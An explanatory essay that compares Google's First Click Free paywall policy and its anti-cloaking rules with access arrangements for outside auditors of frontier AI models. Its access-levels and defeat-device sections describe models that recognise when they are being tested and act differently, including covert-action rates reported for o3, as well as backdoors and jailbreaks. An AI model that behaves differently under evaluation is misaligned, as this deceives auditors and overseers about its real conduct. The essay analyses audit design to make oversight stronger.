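# Google's First Click Free policy and conditional access for outside auditors of AI models

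## Background on crawlers, paywalls and outside auditors

First Click Free was a Google search policy, in force from 2007 to 2017, for publishers that charge for their articles. To get full visibility in Google's results, a publisher had to show its paid articles to Google's indexing program and let readers who arrived from Google read them free. AI companies now face requests to open their own restricted material. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Could AI companies be required to give such auditors access in exchange for something they want, as publishers were required to offer free reading in exchange for full visibility in search?

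### How a page reaches the search results

Google divides the work of its search engine into crawling, indexing and serving. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages so that a search engine or an AI company can index or use them, and Google's is called Googlebot. Because there is no central register of web pages, Googlebot discovers most new pages by following links from pages it has already visited, and finds others through lists that site owners submit. It skips pages that a site owner has closed to crawlers and cannot reach some pages that require a login.

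In the indexing stage, Google's software analyses the text, images and title of each page, groups near-duplicates and picks one page to represent each group. Google stores the results in its index, a database covering hundreds of billions of pages. When somebody types a query, the software looks for matches in the index and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including relevance and the searcher's language and location. Google does not accept payment for a higher rank or guarantee any page a place.

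Google searches its stored copies of web pages, so if Googlebot never fetched the ninth paragraph of a publisher's article, a search for a name that appears only in that paragraph will not find the article.

A paywall asks visitors to register or pay before the article appears, and Google's crawlers "can't fill out a registration or payment form", as Cohen, a Google product manager, wrote in *Google and paid content* (2009). (Some paywalls send the whole article to the browser and use a script to hide it from non-subscribers, a method that Google calls unreliable in guidance covered by Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search On JavaScript-Based Paywalls* (2025).) A publisher with a paywall that withholds the text can block Googlebot along with other non-subscribers and lose most of its search traffic for the hidden text, or it can recognise Googlebot and make an exception for it alone.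 Such an exception conflicts with one of Google's older rules.

### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing a crawler one page and human visitors another. The usual example, from Google's *Enabling more high quality content for users* (2017), is a spammer who shows the search engine healthy food recipes and shows visitors an offer for diet pills. Every request for a web page carries a label that identifies the program making it. The spammer's server uses this label to send the recipes to Googlebot, Google's crawler, and the offer to everyone else. Google indexes the recipes and ranks the page in recipe searches, and people who click the result see the diet pill offer.

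Google's spam policy defines cloaking as showing users and search engines different content with the intent to manipulate rankings and mislead users. Sites that do this may rank lower or be removed from the results. A newspaper that sends Googlebot the full article and sends readers a payment form also shows them different content, but for a different reason, which software has trouble detecting. In 2017, Google warned publishers that it might mistake an unlabelled paywall for cloaking and remove the pages.

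One remedy is a same-version rule, which requires that the public get what the inspector sees. Matt Cutts, a Google engineer who worked against search spam, stated a strict form of it in his blog post *A quick word about cloaking*. He wrote that visitors should get the page that Googlebot saw, and that this "should happen for every click from a Google search result". First Click Free applied the same idea to paid articles. Google's present spam policy is looser and allows a paywall if Google sees what anyone with access to the paid material would see, even if the general public sees nothing. Of the two forms, the looser one could carry over to auditing, since an auditor often examines material that the public will never see and still needs to know that it is genuine.

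### What an AI company holds

An AI company restricts access to more kinds of material than a newspaper does. The companies that matter most here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. An outsider might want to see at least four kinds of material from them.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of disclosure about training data, the text, code, images and other material from which a model learned. At a minimum, a company lists the topics and websites it excluded and the "dual-use" subjects (useful for both peaceful and harmful ends) it included. A fuller account gives the share of dual-use material and estimates how much got past the filters. At the most comprehensive level, the company breaks down the whole dataset, explains how it selected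 and filtered the contents, and lets outsiders run controlled queries on it. Of these disclosures, only the queries could show whether the dataset included a particular newspaper article.

Anyone with an account can generate new outputs from the model, but only the company holds the logs of what it has already written to users. Those logs show how the model behaved when nobody was testing it, whereas new outputs show what it can do when a tester asks. The logs also contain many private conversations, a problem that paid news articles did not pose.

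An AI model consists of the design of its network and its weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, which is one reason companies withhold them. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the defence think tank RUSI, lists model theft among seven security risks of outside access. Others include stolen credentials and access that outlasts the test. Google, which has its own models to protect, helped pay for the study, but the risks are real. Running a model also produces activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network, which outsiders normally can't see either.

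The last kind of evidence is records of how people made decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists board minutes, approval emails, incident reports, internal test results and logs of computing use among the things an auditor might need, along with interviews with staff and directors. An auditor might learn from the records whether executives knew of a fault before release and went ahead anyway, which testing the model can't reveal.

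An outside evaluator is an independent body that tests what a model can do or how it behaves. An outside auditor uses non-public information to check a company's claims and practices against a standard, and may run or commission evaluations as part of the audit. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how little the auditor has to take on trust.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

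*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing to describe how much of an AI model's inner workings an outsider can see.

With black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. This is enough to check, for example, whether the model refuses to help with a cyberattack. The company can also supply a "helpful-only" variant, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse, so that the tester can learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so they can easily miss a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour).

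*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says auditors should have at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system would behave in practice. That is a good argument, but it holds only if the company gives auditors the version it releases and the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester who can see these probabilities can multiply those of the tokens in a dangerous answer to get the chance of that exact answer, even if the model almost never gives it. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000. A black-box tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer (0.9999 to the power of 1,000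 is roughly 0.90) and may conclude that the model is safe. The grey-box tester can calculate the chance directly, but only for the wordings he or she thinks to check. The probabilities can also expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that outsiders can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

White-box access gives evaluators full access to a model's weights and inner workings. They need it, for example, to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested when its written reasoning doesn't show this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports what Anthropic found when it examined its model Mythos Preview. The model's reasoning mentioned a test at a rate of 0.8%. Tools that read its activations, which an evaluator limited to the model's text could not have used, put unspoken recognition at 6.5%.

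The difference matters because recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested. The 6.5% figure should be treated with caution because it is inferred from activations, which are harder to interpret than sentences. Apollo Research also earns its income by testing models for deception, so it stands to gain from deeper access. But the o3 result supports the same conclusion without relying on activations.

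The boundaries between the levels are blurry. Charnock and colleagues count a model's raw written reasoning as black-box material, while Brundage and colleagues class it as grey-box. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, is grey-box for Charnock and colleagues and closer to white-box for Casper and colleagues. Training data causes the most confusion. Hurel and colleagues include it in white-box access, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically leaves it out. Casper and colleagues put data, code and documents in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. This is the safer usage, because a company can give an auditor all of a model's weights without sharing other information, such as who approved the release. An audit's access label therefore means little without a list of what the auditor saw.

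### An analogy and three questions

In both settings, a holder restricts access to its material. A publisher restricts its articles, and an AI company restricts its data, logs, weights and records. An inspector, such as a crawler or an auditor, wants to see this material. A gatekeeper may control something the holder wants, such as search visibility, a ranking or permission to sell. Access is conditional when the holder opens its material in return for what the gatekeeper controls. Google was both inspector and gatekeeper, which made its bargain easy to enforce. An AI auditor usually has nothing to withhold except a favourable report. Governments probably have leverage over AI companies that other outsiders lack, as *Model access for third parties*, an essay on the gap between insiders' and outsiders' access, suggests.

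No one seems to have compared First Click Free with AI auditing before, so the analogy is untested. The nearest precedent is *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that likens some AI models to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut emissions while they lasted. The preprint finds the same three parts in AI cases: a way to detect the test, a concealed switch that changes the behaviour, and a gap between the tested result and the real one. Cloaking also fits this pattern, with the web server as the detector. The Volkswagen case differs on consent, because the law required carmakers to pass the test, whereas publishers could decline Google's terms.

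Whether the analogy fits a particular arrangement depends partly on what each side gives and gets. Under First Click Free, a publisher gave Google's crawler the full text and searchers a free article, and in return Google indexed its paid journalism. If the holder of an AI model gets nothing for disclosing information to an auditor, the disclosure is either a favour or a legal duty, and the comparison with Google's bargain starts to fail.

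In search, the worry was that the crawler saw something better than the visitor did. With AI, a company might show the auditor a tamer model than the one it sells, or sell a tamer model than the one its own staff use. *Model access for third parties* ranks the second possibility, that the best internal models never reach outsiders, as the most severe source of the gap between the inspected model and the real one. A mismatch can also arise without bad faith. Charnock and colleagues observe that a model may change a good deal during the 20 business days before release, so that evaluators end up having tested a version that no longer exists.

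A publisher that declined First Click Free could still offer Google a preview page to index, usually the headline and first few paragraphs. Cohen conceded that paid content might rank lower than free content because fewer people read it and link to it. A publisher that refused openly could therefore lose some traffic, while one that used cloaking could be removed from Google altogether. The consequences for an AI company that turns an auditor away depend on who sent the auditor, and there may be none where access is voluntary.

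## The rules of First Click Free, 2007 to 2017

In June 2006 the New York Times was letting search engines' crawlers read articles that human visitors could open only after logging in. Marshall Simmonds, who had made the paper's site easier to search, said that Google and Yahoo both knew about this and wanted the content, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New York Times Allowed to Cloak Content?* (2006). This was cloaking under Google's published rules. First Click Free officially allowed such exceptions on the condition that readers who came from Google could read the article too.

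Google had put the policy in writing by 21 May 2007, when Search Engine Roundtable's *How To Allow Google News To Index Your Subscription Only Source?* (2007) quoted a Google News help page calling First Click Free "our preferred solution". That September, *First click free* (Cacioppo, 2007), written by an intern on the Google News support team, described it as an existing feature. But Google's *First Click Free update* (2015) dates the policy to "around ten years ago", or about 2005. Both dates may be right, because the 2007 help page mentions earlier arrangements with other subscription news services.

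At first the policy covered only Google News. Google's staff disagreed about whether it extended to ordinary web search, which usually sent newspapers more visitors. In June 2008 Matt Cutts told a conference that it did. About a day later his colleague John Mueller wrote on a Google forum that the policy was "currently reserved for Google News". Cutts then confirmed that it included web search, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Can Google's First Click Free Program be Used for Web Search?* (2008) records. Google published written rules on 17 October in *First Click Free for Web Search* (2008).

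### One visit, step by step

A newspaper that wants Google to index the full text of a paywalled article first makes sure that its robots.txt file does not exclude the article. This file lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

Googlebot then requests the page, identifying itself with a label called a user agent. Anyone can fake the label, so the newspaper's server also checks the IP address the request came from. In 2007 Google told publishers to look for a particular block of 4,096 addresses. Cutts described a more reliable check in a comment on *The cost of First Click Free*, a 2008 post on technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog, Rough Type. The server looks up the name registered for the address, confirms that it belongs to googlebot.com, and then checks that the name leads back to the same address. If both checks succeed, the server sends the full text instead of the paywall.

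When a reader later clicks on the article in Google's results, the browser normally sends a Referer header (the misspelling is standard) with the address of the page that contained the link. If that address is on a Google domain, such as www.google.com or www.google.de, the server sends the same full text that it sent to Googlebot.

If the reader then clicked on another story, the Referer header contained the newspaper's own address, and the server could show the paywall. But if an article was split over several pages, the reader had to be able to finish it. Google suggested using cookies, small files stored by the browser, to keep track.

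The server could verify the crawler far better than it could verify the reader. The reader's browser supplies the Referer header, and Philipp Lenssen, a blogger who wrote about Google, pointed out under Carr's post that people could fake the header. Most didn't need to, because they could paste a headline into Google and click on the result, as Carr admitted he had often done with the Wall Street Journal.

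### Terms of the exchange

The central rule was that the page shown to readers who came from Google "must be identical to the content that is shown to Googlebot". This applied only to those readers, so somebody who followed a link to the same article from a blog could still hit the paywall.

Google could check whether a site showed its crawler a different page from the one it showed readers. *Wall Street Journal vs. Google* (DSHR's Blog, 2017) quotes a description of the check by Chuck McManis, who worked at Google until 2010. After the crawler's visit, Google would fetch the page again, using an IP address and settings that suggested a human visitor. If the content had changed, Google would typically drop the page and penalise the site. For First Click Free, the disguised visit would presumably also have needed a Google address in its Referer header, since sites were allowed to show a paywall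 to visitors who hadn't come from Google.

Publishers could choose which restricted pages to open. They did not have to sign up to use the policy in web search, but Google asked to be told if they used it in Google News. Opening a page gave a publisher a good chance of visibility, but Google did not guarantee that it would index every page that met the conditions.

Letting publishers choose which pages to open is a poor model for auditing. Google wanted more material to search, and an article that a publisher held back did not make the others less useful. An auditor is looking for problems, and a company that chooses which records to open can leave out the ones that show them.

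At first, under the 2008 rules, a site had to show the full text to anyone who arrived from a Google results page, however often they came. In the forum thread *Google Clarifies "First Click Free"* (Receptional Andy, 2008), a webmaster complained that people could "basically search your entire site via Google without ever registering".

Google gave way on 1 December 2009, allowing publishers to limit each user to five free views a day and to decide how to count them, according to its *Changes in First Click Free* (2009). On the same day, Rupert Murdoch, the founder of News Corp, attacked online aggregators at a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, according to eWeek's *Google Caps First Click Free at Five Pages to Appease Publishers*. John Fry, who ran the British newspaper group Johnston Press, told The Independent that five articles a day "doesn't really resolve the issue".

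On 29 September 2015 Google cut the minimum from five free articles a day to three, because people were reading on several devices. A publisher that counted each device separately had been giving up to 15 free articles a day to a reader with a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone. The new minimum reduced that to nine, according to Search Engine Land's *Google News “First Click Free” Gets Less Free To Appease Publishers*.

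The daily limit, a form of metering, also weakened the same-version rule. From 2009, a reader who clicked on a sixth article in a day could get a registration page even though Googlebot had seen the full text. Google described this combination as cloaking in its notice of the change, but now permitted it once a reader had used up the day's allowance. Cohen, who announced the limit to news publishers, argued that the rule still protected "the typical user".

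### The preview alternative

A publisher that did not want to give away full articles could offer a preview page instead, which Google would index. Showing the preview was not cloaking, because Google's crawler and readers got the same page. Google News labeled these listings "subscription."

Publishers could also block the crawler. The trade site Search Engine Land listed another option in an October 2009 interview with Cohen, *Josh Cohen Of Google News On Paywalls, Partnerships & Working With Publishers*. The table compares these arrangements.

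| Arrangement | What Googlebot read | What a reader from Google saw | Label in Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Click Free | Full article | Full article, up to the daily limit | None |
| Preview | Preview | The same preview, then the paywall | "Subscription" |
| Subscription listing (Google News only) | Full article | Summary, then the paywall | "Subscription" |
| Crawler blocked | Nothing | No listing for the text | None |

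The subscription listing replaced the same-version rule with a warning label. Google's notice of December 2009 seems to rule out this listing, yet Search Engine Land still described it in 2015, in *Is It Time For Google To Rank News Content Behind Paywalls Better?*. Either Google tolerated the practice or Search Engine Land had misread the rules.

One of the preview's two disadvantages for a publisher was that searches missed any text the preview left out. In 2017, after the Wall Street Journal left First Click Free, Search Engine Land searched Google for sentences that came after the first 80 words of the newspaper's articles. Google did not find them, according to *No more free ride*.

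The other was the lower ranking that Cohen conceded. He said paid pages ranked lower because they were less popular, not because they were paid. He told Search Engine Land that people tended to skip subscription results in Google News, and the algorithm treated the missing clicks as a sign that a result was less relevant. Google later declined three times to say whether this was still true.

Cohen's distinction matters for judging Google's motives, but it made little difference to a publisher's traffic. Google also influenced how popular a page was. Newsonomics' *'Whole New World' for Publishers as Google Finally Scraps First Click Free* (2017) reports that the "subscription" labels worked as warnings and sent many readers elsewhere. The labels could therefore lower a page's ranking, because Google ranked pages partly by clicks.

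### What each side gained and gave up

First Click Free was a kind of tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of material. Googlebot could read every article that a publisher opened, while people could read only the articles they reached through Google, and after 2009 they could count on only a few of those each day. The same-version rule applied to the content of each page, but not to the number of pages each audience could read.

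Publishers gained readers they would otherwise have missed. In March 2008 Gordon McLeod, who ran the Wall Street Journal's digital network, told a search conference that the paper had been ruining its own visibility by keeping everything behind the paywall. Corbin (2008), in *WSJ*, summarised him as saying that nobody would find an article through a search engine, however good or early it was. With the full text indexed, a publisher could show advertisements to visitors and try to sell them subscriptions.

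In return, publishers lost some control over how much they gave away. Three articles a day is about 90 a month, while many paywalls otherwise stopped non-subscribers after five or ten. A reader could double that number by using both a phone and a laptop, and increase it further by switching between browsers. One publisher gave Newsonomics this arithmetic to explain why the policy discouraged people from subscribing. But it describes the most determined readers and gives little indication of how many of them would have paid.

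Google gained text that its crawler could not otherwise reach, and fewer searchers blamed it for sending them to a payment form. In return, it gave publishers visibility, which it could easily provide, and relaxed its cloaking rule somewhat. Neither side paid the other. McManis thought that Google valued free reading because it kept Google everyone's first choice for search, and that Google would have accepted a fee or a promise to carry only Google's advertisements instead.

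### Early objections

Carr's post appeared within days of the October 2008 rules. He began by observing that the web people see through Google "is no longer the web you see" without it. He quoted Lenssen's warning that publishers might create one free site for Google's users and another for "second-class web citizens". Carr thought the policy was good for publishers and readers, but he feared that it would strengthen Google's hold on search. He also doubted that the policy was consistent with the spirit of Google's ban on cloaking.

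Cutts replied that the policy was not exclusive and that Yahoo or Microsoft could adopt the same one. Another blogger, Ingram, added in *Nick Carr is wrong on Google* that publishers would be foolish not to offer the same free article to visitors from any search engine. Carr agreed that publishers could do this, but said they had much less reason to, because no other search engine sent them as many readers.

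The New York Times launched its paywall in March 2011 and allowed everybody 20 articles a month. Sullivan (2011), in *The New York Times Paywall Meters All Google Visits*, found that after he had used these up, links from Twitter and ordinary websites still opened any article. Visitors from Google, Yahoo and Bing could open only five a day. Five was the minimum that Google required, and the newspaper made it the limit for Google and its main rivals.

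Ingram was partly right, since the paper treated the three big search engines alike. Carr was right that what people saw now depended on how they had arrived, though in this case Google's users were treated worse. Some webmasters objected more bluntly that Google was "dictating the rules". Others in the same 2008 forum thread replied, correctly, that any publisher could stay out, but Google would not then index the full text.

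### Loose enforcement against large publishers

Cutts said in 2008 that Google had removed magazine and newspaper content for cloaking. McManis recalled that Google disliked exempting any site because a criminal had once acquired a domain Google trusted and used the exemption to spread malicious software.

Most of the evidence from later years, by contrast, comes from Danny Sullivan, the journalist who tested the New York Times paywall. His evidence consists of individual cases he came across, so it cannot show how often Google let breaches pass.

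In early 2012 Sullivan found he could not open some Wall Street Journal articles from Google. The paper told him that since the previous summer it had kept a few of its top stories out of First Click Free to encourage subscriptions. The rules allowed this, because publishers could choose which pages to include and Google's stored copies of these stories contained only the summary. Google should have labelled the stories "subscription" but had not. Search Engine Land's *WSJ Pulls Back On What Google Searchers Can Read For Free* suggests that Google had no way to label a site that was only partly in the scheme.

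A 2014 case is harder to excuse. Sullivan clicked on a letter in the Financial Times by Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, and the text loaded and then disappeared behind a demand to register or take a survey. The survey ran on one of Google's own products. About a month earlier, Google had told Sullivan that publishers in First Click Free should not use survey barriers. Sullivan concluded in *How Google Fails To Enforce “First Click Free”* that Google was not serious about the policy.

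These accounts are compatible if Google cared more about some breaches than others. A page that fools the crawler can expose searchers to fraud, while a newspaper's survey only annoys them. Removing the big newspapers would also have hurt Google, which wanted them in its results.

Sullivan found the lapses by clicking on search results, which any reader could do. Outsiders have no similar way to check what an AI company has shown an auditor in private, so lax enforcement there would be harder to spot.

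Exposure did sometimes seem to work. In February 2017, when the Wall Street Journal pulled all its sections out of First Click Free, Sullivan asked the paper and Google why its articles carried no "subscription" label. Labels then appeared in Google News, but not in web search, where he believed they were also required. The paper said it had done what Google asked, and Google did not explain the delay.

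## Why First Click Free ended

The Wall Street Journal tested limits on free access through Google before leaving First Click Free. In 2016 it stopped 40% of its audience from reading free through Google. Early in 2017 it ended this free access to four sections (Business, Markets, Politics and Opinion) for two weeks, and subscriptions rose by 86%, according to the trade site Digiday. In February it withdrew the rest of its content from First Click Free.

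### Getting around the meter

By then publishers in the scheme had to give each reader from Google three free articles a day. Bloomberg's *WSJ Ends Google Users' Free Ride, Then Fades in Search Results* reported in June 2017 that, according to Suzi Watford, the Journal's chief marketing officer, nearly a million people a month were abusing this limit. They pasted headlines into Google and clicked on the results, as Nicholas Carr had admitted doing in 2008, and then cleared their cookies. The meter relied on a cookie in the reader's browser, so anybody who deleted it looked like a new visitor.

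Publishers had to let readers from Google open their first three articles without registering. Without a compulsory login to tie the count to a person, a publisher often didn't know whom it was counting.

Switching browsers or devices also reset the count. News Corp owns both the Journal and The Australian. News Corp Australia's *Submission to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2018) says a reader of The Australian with two browsers on each of three devices could open 18 free stories a day. The company told the regulator that only 3% of users saw a paywall.

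Many of the million evaders would have read something else rather than pay the Journal. But they equaled nearly half the paper's subscribers, who numbered about 2.2 million. If one evader in a hundred had paid the standard rate of $396 a year, the Journal would have earned roughly $4 million more a year.

### Fewer visitors, more subscribers

After the withdrawal, non-subscribers who came from Google saw only the opening of an article. Traffic from Google fell by 44%, and the rate at which visitors became paying customers rose fourfold. Visits from social media grew by 34%, which kept total traffic flat. Watford said advertising revenue did not suffer.

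Google's crawler now received only the openings too, and Google ranked the articles lower. In August 2017 the Journal's traffic from Google search was 38% lower than a year earlier and its traffic from Google News was 89% lower, according to Fox Business' *Google Offers Olive Branch to Publishers by Relaxing Policy on Subscription Sites*. The "subscription" label may explain part of the difference, since Google said it used the label only in Google News, according to Search Engine Land's *Wall Street Journal’s Google traffic drops 44%*.

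The table helps assess whether the trade was worth it. The Journal did not publish its conversion rate, so the table applies the reported changes to an invented rate of 0.1%.

| | Visits from Google | Share who subscribe | New subscribers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside First Click Free | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| Outside, after a 44% loss of visits | 56,000 | 0.4% | 224 |
| Outside, at break-even | 25,000 | 0.4% | 100 |

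On these numbers, the paper more than doubles its new subscribers, and it could lose up to 75% of its visits from Google without being worse off. That threshold doesn't depend on the starting conversion rate. If the rate rises by a factor of *k*, the publisher breaks even when it loses 1 − 1/*k* of those visits.

The calculation assumes that the fourfold rise applies to visitors from Google. Watford may have meant all visitors, in which case the figure is weak evidence about visitors from search. The break-even point also depends on the rate staying at 0.4% however many visitors left, which nobody tested.

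The remaining visitors may also have been more interested in subscribing. Somebody who clicks on a result labelled "subscription" is a better prospect than somebody who pastes in headlines to avoid paying. When the second kind of visitor leaves, the conversion rate rises even if nobody new subscribes. But even if none of the 44,000 lost visits would have led to a subscription, the original 100 subscribers would now come from 56,000 visits, a rate of only 0.18%. To reach 0.4%, the paper must also have gained subscribers.

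It is harder to say what caused the gain, and the only account comes from the publisher, which was in dispute with Google. The Journal had begun rewriting its sales messages the previous summer, and found that it sold more subscriptions when it stated the price up front and told people they could cancel at any time. It had also put its free arts and lifestyle sections behind the paywall. There was also an unusual amount of political news. The paper added a record 110,000 subscribers in the last three months of 2016, before it had fully left First Click Free, and credited much of that to interest in Donald Trump. The two-week test is probably better evidence than the fourfold figure, because it counted subscriptions and left less time for other things to change. But two weeks may have been too short for the full loss of search traffic to appear.

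### When it paid to comply

A publisher had reason to comply as long as the visibility it gained was worth more than the revenue it lost to free reading and paywall evasion. This comparison includes advertising as well as subscriptions, because the publisher loses some advertising revenue with every lost visit.

In the example above, leaving First Click Free gains the site 124 subscribers and loses it 44,000 visits. At $396 each, those subscribers would pay about $49,000 in a year, or $1.12 per lost visit, far more than a news site can expect to earn from advertisements on one visit. But the Journal was selling some subscriptions at $12 for 12 weeks. If all 124 people took that offer and then cancelled, they would pay $1,488, or about three cents per lost visit, and advertising might well have earned more. The result therefore depended heavily on renewals, which the figures from early 2017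 were too early to show.

Independent evidence shows that a tighter paywall can make money. Aral and Dhillon (2017), in an early draft of *Digital Paywall Design*, point out that readers can't judge a newspaper until they have read some of it. A publisher that gives away too little leaves them unsure whether they would like the rest, while giving away too much removes the reason to subscribe. The two MIT researchers had seven months of data on individual readers of the New York Times, which had changed how many articles and which sections non-subscribers could read for free. Aral and Dhillon (2020), the final version of the paper, reports that the changes cut reading by about 9.9% and raised subscriptions by 31%. The new subscription revenue exceeded the lost advertising revenue, leaving the newspaper more than $230,000 ahead. The Times kept its place in Google's results, so this was a milder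 experiment than the Journal's.

The Journal also reached readers through social media. From the summer of 2016, its subscribers and staff could share links there that anyone could open for free. By the time the Journal left First Click Free, these links had raised its traffic from social media, mostly Facebook, by 30%. The paper treated sharing as a perk of membership and still gave articles away, but on terms it had chosen.

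A publisher that readers can reach by a second route loses less by refusing, because it loses only the visits it can't replace. The Journal's figures give a rough idea of how strong its position was. If only Google and social media traffic changed, a 34% rise in visits from social media could cancel a 44% fall in visits from Google only if social media had been sending about 1.3 times as many visitors as Google beforehand (0.44 ÷ 0.34). Some of the social growth would have happened anyway, since link sharing came first, but a publisher that is already growing elsewhere is still in a better position to leave.

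The Information, a technology publication that charged $399 a year, had even less reason to comply. It gave Google's users nothing free, because its Silicon Valley readers were more likely to find its articles through social media. Its founder, Jessica Lessin, told Bloomberg that schemes like Google's had "not proven to be as beneficial as many publishers thought". A general newspaper that relied on search was in a weaker position, because Google had over 90% of the world's search market (Meyer, 2017, *Here's Why You Will Soon Find Fewer Free Articles On Google*) and no rival search engine could replace the lost traffic.

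### Sampling or punishment?

Google argued that free articles helped publishers sell subscriptions. It compared First Click Free to letting people flip through newspapers and magazines in a shop before buying one. Google also said that its experiments had found some users avoiding subscription sites, and that people who didn't know what was behind a paywall often went to a free site instead. These claims fit Aral and Dhillon's account of why sampling works, but they don't show that three articles a day was the right amount or that Google should have been the one to set it.

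Watford complained that the Journal was "being discriminated against as a paid news site". Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said that publishers who refused First Click Free "virtually disappear from a search". IT Pro's *Google flips focus from free news to subscription support* quotes his remark from The Guardian. News Corp Australia later called the policy "coercive" because publishers had to either give away much of their work or lose the visits that led to new subscriptions.

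Danny Sullivan, then still a journalist, wrote in Search Engine Land that Google's rules had made the fall in traffic likely, that the Journal knew this when it left First Click Free, and that new subscriptions might have more than covered the loss.

Sullivan was right that the Journal had fair warning, but that doesn't settle whether the rule was fair. Part of the loss was unavoidable, because no search engine can match a query to text it doesn't have. But Google had also chosen not to index the full text of a paywalled article in web search unless readers could open it free. It dropped that condition in October 2017, which suggests that the old rule was more a policy choice than a technical need. Still, "punished" is a strong word. Google had an interest in sparing its users a payment form, and it applied the same terms to every publisher, at least officially.

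### Google gives way

Thomson broke the news on 12 September 2017, when he told a Goldman Sachs conference that Google was ready to end First Click Free. Google said only that it had nothing to announce. Thomson, who had once called the company a "tapeworm in the intestines of the internet", now praised its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The two had reportedly had a breakthrough at a media gathering in Sun Valley, Idaho, that July.

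Google officially announced the end of First Click Free on 2 October, in *Driving the future of digital subscriptions*. Richard Gingras, its vice-president for news, wrote that the company had acted on its own research, feedback from publishers and months of experiments with the New York Times and the Financial Times.

The timing only partly supports crediting the Journal's withdrawal for the end of First Click Free. Google said in October 2017 that it had been studying the policy's effects with publishers for the past year, so the work had started before the Journal fully left. The withdrawal probably added pressure, because it took the full text of a major newspaper out of Google's index and gave other publishers an example of how to leave and gain subscribers.

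Google also had commercial reasons. It was planning tools to help publishers find likely subscribers and to let readers subscribe with one click through their Google accounts. TheWrap's *Google’s Ending of ‘First Click Free’ Policy Will ‘Be Profoundly Positive’* quotes Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, as saying, "If publishers aren't successful, we can't be successful." Search Engine Land's *Google* reports that Gingras said Google would take no share of the subscription revenue. Six months later, News Corp Australia cited reports that Google would take 5 to 15%.

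Other publishers were pleased too. Mayhew (2017) reports in *End of Google’s ‘first click free’ policy hailed as ‘victory’* that John Gapper, a columnist at the Financial Times, called the change a "long awaited victory" and wrote that free news had carried a heavy cost, including for Google itself.

It is unclear how much the change helped. In News Corp's *NWSA Q3 2018 Earnings Call*, Thomson said that it had already benefited the company's newspapers. But the Journal's digital-only subscriptions grew by 24% in the year to March 2018, compared with about 36% in the year to September 2017 (*NWSA Q1 2018 Earnings Call*). Growth tends to slow as the total gets larger, so the subscription figures neither confirm nor refute Thomson's claim.

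### Flexible sampling

Google's new policy, Flexible Sampling, let publishers decide how many free articles to offer, if any. Google recommended two methods. One was a meter, with ten free articles a month as a starting point. The other was a "lead-in", which shows everybody the first few sentences of an article, or its first 50 to 100 words.

Google preferred a monthly meter to a daily one partly because it allows smaller steps. Going from three free articles a day to two cuts a publisher's offer by a third, while going from ten a month to nine cuts it by a tenth. A monthly meter also stops regular readers whom a daily one would miss. Somebody who reads one article every day never reaches a daily limit of three, but uses up a monthly limit of ten on the tenth day. That reader is more likely to pay than somebody who opens four articles in one afternoon and never returns.

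Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance* recommends that most daily news publishers offer between six and ten free articles a month. It reports that users become markedly less satisfied when they meet a paywall more than 10% of the time. At that level, roughly 3% of the audience has usually seen one. The share of the audience is smaller because the heaviest readers meet the paywall repeatedly. Google does not explain how it measured satisfaction or say how far it fell.

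News Corp Australia had used the same 3% to show that First Click Free was too generous. Google therefore advised caution at about the level of paywall exposure that a publisher had found intolerably low. Google was measuring whether searchers were content, while News Corp wanted some of them to be annoyed enough to subscribe. After 2017, publishers could choose the level of exposure themselves.

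The amount a publisher offers for free might still affect its ranking. Gingras told Search Engine Land that the amount of free sampling would not affect rankings at all. But Google warns in its guidance that restricting access could "unintentionally impact article ranking", and Gingras wrote that if publishers offered too little, fewer people would click on their links or share them. These statements can all be true if Google does not penalize publishers directly but its software still responds to what readers do. Josh Cohen had drawn much the same distinction in 2009.

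In its *Submission to ACCC Digital Platforms Inquiry* (2018), News Corp Australia argued that people who hit a paywall go straight back to the search results, and that Google's software treats this as a sign that the page was irrelevant. The company had asked Google to confirm this but got no confirmation, so the claim rests mainly on outside studies of what affects rankings.

The company had firmer evidence for another complaint, that Google had replaced First Click Free with a new condition, the use of AMP, a format for fast-loading mobile pages that Google was promoting. On 9 April 2018 The Australian published Newspoll, its own opinion poll, and its articles featured prominently in desktop searches for the poll. On phones, none of them appeared in the row of top stories. The publishers in that row used AMP, but The Australian did not offer its paid articles in that format.

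### A declaration in place of identical treatment

Once publishers could show Googlebot an article and everyone else a paywall, Google needed another way to distinguish them from spammers. It asked publishers to label the hidden text with structured data, which describes a page in a standard form that software can read. Google's *Structured data for subscription and paywalled content (CreativeWork)* sets out the steps.

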